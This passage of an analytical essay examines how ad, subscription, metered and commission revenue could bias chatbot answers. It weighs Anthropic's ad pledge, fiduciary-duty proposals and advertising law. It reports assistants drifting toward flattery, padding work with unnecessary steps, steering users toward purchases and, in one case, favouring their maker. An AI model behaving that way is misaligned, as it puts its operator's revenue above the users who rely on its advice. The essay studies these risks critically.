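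His stronger point was that Anthropic "serves an expensive product to rich people", while OpenAI wants to reach billions who can't pay for subscriptions. He claimed, without giving figures, that more people use ChatGPT for free in Texas than use Claude in the whole United States. ChatGPT does have far more users. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* cites a forecast that 36.6% of US internet users will use ChatGPT in 2026 and 5.4% will use Claude. When ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, the venture capital firm a16z estimated that 5% to 10% of them paid, which leaves at least 720 million who didn't.

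Claude has a free version too, and Anthropic says it also widens access by training educators in over 60 countries and giving discounts to nonprofits. It may also consider cheaper plans and regional prices. None of this would replace a free service for hundreds of millions of people.

However, OpenAI already lets free users turn off ads in exchange for fewer messages, so users who accept ads get a larger message allowance. That may matter a lot to a student who relies on a free account. But the access argument only justifies selling ads. Ads could pay for free access and still slant the answers.

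### What other kinds of income reward

Every way of charging for an assistant rewards something besides helpfulness, so Anthropic's claim in February that Claude's "only incentive is to give a helpful answer" is too strong.

| Source of income | What increases it | Possible effect on answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ads paid per click | Conversations that lead to a click | More offers to compare products, less complete answers |
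| Fixed subscriptions | People who renew or upgrade | Flattery, or weaker free answers |
| Metered use | More work per customer | Longer answers and unnecessary steps |
| Commissions | More purchases, and more expensive ones | Advice to buy when a repair would do |

Anthropic earns most of its revenue from metered use, for which it charges according to how much work Claude does. Digiday's *Anthropic’s ad bill is soaring, according to IPO filing* (2026) reports that these fees brought in $13.1 billion of the company's $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026. Subscriptions made up the rest. If Claude could fix a faulty program for $2 of use but ran unnecessary checks that raised the charge to $3, Anthropic would earn 50% more. But business customers watch their bills, so they are more likely to notice the extra charge than a free user is to notice a missing suggestion, and many can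 cut their use or leave at short notice.

With a fixed-price subscription, an extra message costs the company money and earns nothing directly, but the company still gains if flattery makes people renew.

Commissions would recreate much of the problem with ads. If an assistant's owner earned 3% of whatever the student bought, it would get $24 from an $800 laptop and $1.80 from a $60 memory upgrade. Even if every shop paid the same rate, so that none could buy a better place and the answer kept its narrow neutrality, the owner would earn about 13 times as much if the student replaced her laptop instead of upgrading it.

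Anthropic already has an indirect interest in shopping. In September it released code that retailers can use to build their own shopping agents on Claude. If those agents sell more, retailers have a reason to pay for more use of Claude. Anthropic's *Building Commerce Agents with Claude* advertises "carts up to 35% larger" and shoppers who are 60% more likely to complete a purchase. These are the company's own figures, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Built the Shopping Brain and Skipped the Wallet* points out, and the code includes no checkout or ads. People who talk to a retailer's agent should know that it represents the retailer. The sales incentive would affect other Claude users only if Anthropic trained the underlying model to sell better.

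Shirley Marschall, an ad technology expert, predicted in Digiday's *Anthropic says no to ads but Wall Street may have other ideas* that shops will pay to be among an agent's recommendations. Anthropic's pledge forbids this if the payment changes the answer. It is less clear about commissions that every shop pays at the same rate.

A company that gives up ads has no reason to protect ad clicks or please advertisers, and it has little reason to steer people toward purchases unless it earns commissions instead. It can still optimize for engagement, and its model can still favour its maker, as Claude did when choosing AI services for programmers.

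### Whether the promise will last

Anthropic became a public company in November, and Digiday doubts that it will keep its promise not to run ads. Netflix rejected ads for years, then introduced them in 2022 after losing subscribers. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion on computing and infrastructure, more than 13 years of revenue at its current rate. However, Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, found no plan for ads in the filing, which shows an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. If Anthropic can make money without ads, it has less reason to break a promise it paid to advertise.

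Ordinary shareholders can't force Anthropic to change its ad policy. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' company will hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a trust run by people with no financial interest in Anthropic can elect most of the board. The Los Angeles Times commentary *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) complains that public shareholders will have no say in running the company. That is a fair complaint about accountability, but the same arrangement protects the ad policy from investors who want more revenue, though not from the founders.

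Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Users are among those people but have no priority over the others, and Delaware law gives them no right to sue over how the company balances these interests.

### A legal duty to the user

A fiduciary must put another person's interests first because that person depends on the fiduciary's judgement. Doctors, lawyers and investment advisers have this duty. Chatbots and the companies behind them currently do not. Erickson (2026) points out in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that a chatbot could therefore favour an advertiser without the user's knowledge. Erickson wants companies to disclose or remove such conflicts, and chatbots to decline to answer if a conflict is serious enough. For example, a platform funded by payday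 lenders would have to disclose this when somebody asked about business loans.

Disclosure may not help much. In the bookshop experiment, labelling the sponsored books and warning people about them had no clear effect on what they chose. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, relies less on disclosure and takes a stricter order from existing fiduciary law:

1. If the company can eliminate a conflict of interest, it must.
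2. If it can't, it must neutralize the conflict, so that its own interest doesn't shape its judgement.
3. If it can do neither, it must stop the activity that creates the conflict.

For ChatGPT, elimination would mean selling no ads, while neutralization would mean keeping the ads but preventing their revenue from influencing how OpenAI trains and chooses its models.

Lange argues that a company takes on this duty by how it designs its product. The company controls how the assistant behaves, and users can't check its decisions and come to rely on it over weeks or months. The assistant also presents itself as acting for them, and fiduciary law typically holds people to such an undertaking even if a contract disclaims it. The duty would apply to a general-purpose assistant that somebody has used for months and trusted with personal information.

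The proposal's main advantage in cases of drift is that a breach doesn't require harm. A trustee who invests a client's money in a business she profits from has broken her duty even if the investment does well. The student may never learn that a memory upgrade would have fixed her laptop. Under a fiduciary duty, she would need to show that OpenAI had let ad revenue influence its choice of model, but not that the answer cost her money. She would still need evidence from inside the company. Lange therefore wants independent reviews of training and clear records of who made decisions that affect users, and why.

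Lange also distinguishes metrics by whether using them creates a conflict of interest. Signals of real benefit to users create no conflict. Relying on satisfaction ratings, which are an imperfect guide, is at first a question of competence, but it becomes disloyal if the company knows the ratings are misleading and won't fix them because that would reduce engagement. Using metrics tied to retention or revenue is a conflict from the start. By this standard, OpenAI's use of thumbs-up data in April 2025 was probably a failure of competence. Its use of daily return rates to choose a model was a conflict of interest, even though ChatGPT had no ads.

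The duty's implications for ads themselves are less clear. Lange writes that a conflict of interest breaches the duty even if no one is harmed, but also that commercial interests are allowed as long as they don't take priority over the user's. On the first view, selling ads in ChatGPT might already be a breach, while on the second it would depend on how OpenAI makes its decisions. The meaning of "can" in the first step is just as unclear. OpenAI could drop its ads and lose 4% to 6% of its revenue, but it would answer that free access depends on that money.

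Lange acknowledges three objections that legal scholars Khan and Pozen raised to earlier plans to make online platforms fiduciaries. They argued that the conflict of interest is built into the platforms' business, that courts can't enforce such a duty across so many users, and that calling platforms fiduciaries could displace stronger regulation. Lange replies by limiting the duty to assistants that people rely on over time and by presenting it as an addition to regulation. This helps with the last objection but not much with the first two. Erickson notes that law firms and medical practices cope with fiduciary duties, but they serve far fewer people than ChatGPT, which has 1.2 billion weekly users. At that scale, enforcement would have to rely more on company-wide rules and audits than on individual lawsuits.

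### Whether engagement can be kept out of training

Lange thinks neutralization is harder for an AI company than for a financial adviser. An adviser's commission is separate from the advice, whereas an assistant's engagement metric is closely tied to what the company trains the assistant to do, in ways that current methods "struggle to disentangle". If this is right and the methods don't improve, the third step applies and the company must stop. Lange argues for the claim but doesn't test it.

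The claim is doubtful for metrics that a company chooses to use. OpenAI sets the weight of each reward signal, so it can leave one out. It could also stop using daily return rates to choose between versions, just as a financial firm can pay its advisers a salary instead of a commission. Ad clicks should be even easier to exclude because they come from a separate system.

The claim is more convincing for user ratings, because they mix benefit with pleasantness. Suppose a version's rating is *B* + 0.5*E*, where *B* is how much it helps people and *E* is how pleasant it is, and the two vary independently and by the same amount. If the company keeps the higher-rated of two versions, helpfulness increases by an average of 0.50 standard deviations and pleasantness by 0.25, even though the company isn't using any engagement metric. If the company measured *E* separately, it could subtract 0.5*E*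 from the rating, and pleasantness would no longer rise. In practice, the measurement would be imperfect and some of the rise would remain.

The experiment proposed earlier, which trains copies of one model on different rewards, could test Lange's claim directly. The claim would look right if the copies trained for user benefit became as flattering as those trained on return visits. For now, the evidence suggests that a company can keep ad revenue out of training if it wants to, but that it needs a separate test to keep out people's liking for flattery.

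### Hitzig's proposals and separate teams

Zoë Hitzig, who left OpenAI over the ads, also wants to keep AI widely available. In her *New York Times* essay, republished by DT Next, she noted that top subscriptions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude cost $200 to $250 a month. But she rejected the choice between ads and access only for the wealthy as false, and proposed three alternatives.

The first is a subsidy. Businesses that use AI for valuable work once done by employees would pay a surcharge to fund free or cheap access for everyone else, as US telephone companies pay into a fund for rural and low-income customers. At the Cyber Monday rate of $3 billion a year, a surcharge of about 6% on everything else OpenAI sells would replace its ad revenue, if customers didn't buy less. Hitzig's surcharge would cover fewer customers, so the rate would have to be higher. It would probably also have to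 apply to every AI company, or businesses would move to one that didn't charge it.

A subsidy that replaced ads would remove three risks to neutrality: withholding quality to protect ad clicks, steering users toward monetizable queries, and tuning the chatbot to suit advertisers. It would also weaken the incentive to optimize for engagement, since free users would bring in money only if they later subscribed. If OpenAI collected the surcharge and kept the ads, all four risks would remain. The surcharge also couldn't easily replace the $100 billion a year that OpenAI hopes to earn from ads by the end of the decade, which is twice its current revenue from all sources.

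Her second proposal would allow ads but have a board of independent experts and users' representatives oversee them. The board could make binding decisions on which conversation data the company may use to target ads, what counts as a major policy change, and what users are told. She cites German companies that must give workers seats on their supervisory boards, and Meta's Oversight Board, whose effectiveness critics have questioned. Such a board could have required OpenAI to explain its November edit to the shopping page. But the powers she lists don't cover training or the choice of models, so the board wouldn't close any of the four routes unless it also controlled reward signals and release metrics.

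The third proposal would place people's data under a trust or cooperative with a legal duty to its members. Her model is MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative whose members decide case by case whether researchers may use their health data. A trust could stop OpenAI from linking conversations to later purchases, which would make it harder to learn which answers lead to sales and to steer users toward buying. OpenAI could still count return visits without reading conversations, and it could still soften answers for advertisers.

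The proposal from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights to separate the ad and alignment teams addresses training more directly. If the people responsible for ad revenue had no say in rewards or releases, they couldn't ask for answers that were more commercial, less complete, or milder. This would make it harder for ads to influence the model by any route. But Google had separate teams in 2019, and its ads executives still drew the search team into a revenue emergency. The rule would also have to cover the managers above both teams, and it wouldn't stop an alignment team from deciding by itself to choose models by how many users return each day. Lange would therefore also separate the teams responsible for engagement from those that train and evaluate the model.

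### What advertising law covers

Existing law mainly addresses hidden payment. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices, including ads disguised as independent content. The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans paid promotion in editorial content and paid placement in search results unless the payment is clearly disclosed. Rules like these would probably apply if a sponsor had secretly paid for the mention of insoles in Anthropic's commercial. They would also be relevant if OpenAI took money to favour a laptop maker in ChatGPT's answers without telling users.

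Drift is harder to fit into these rules because nobody has paid for the answer. The EU directive also prohibits companies from hiding the commercial intent of a practice when this is likely to change what people buy. A regulator could try to apply that prohibition to a chatbot trained to lead people toward purchases. The regulator would have to show that an ordinary answer counts as a commercial practice, and that the chatbot suggested mattresses because of revenue and not because they were useful.

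In January 2026, the NYU Stern center called for new rules that would build on two existing efforts, a California law on disclosing AI-generated content (SB-942) and the FTC's work against deceptive synthetic advertising. Labelling text as AI-generated would do little here, since ChatGPT users already know that a machine writes the answers. The center therefore also wants regulators to explicitly ban paid influence over chatbot responses. A ban would strengthen protection against direct influence, but it wouldn't stop drift.

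A company's own promises may give regulators more grounds to act. Hitzig recalls that Facebook presented some privacy changes as giving users more control, and that the FTC found they had made private information public. If OpenAI trained its models on ad clicks while telling users that ads don't influence answers, the FTC could treat that statement as deceptive even though no advertiser had paid for an answer. But this approach covers only what a company has promised, and OpenAI removed one promise in November when it deleted its sentence about partnerships.
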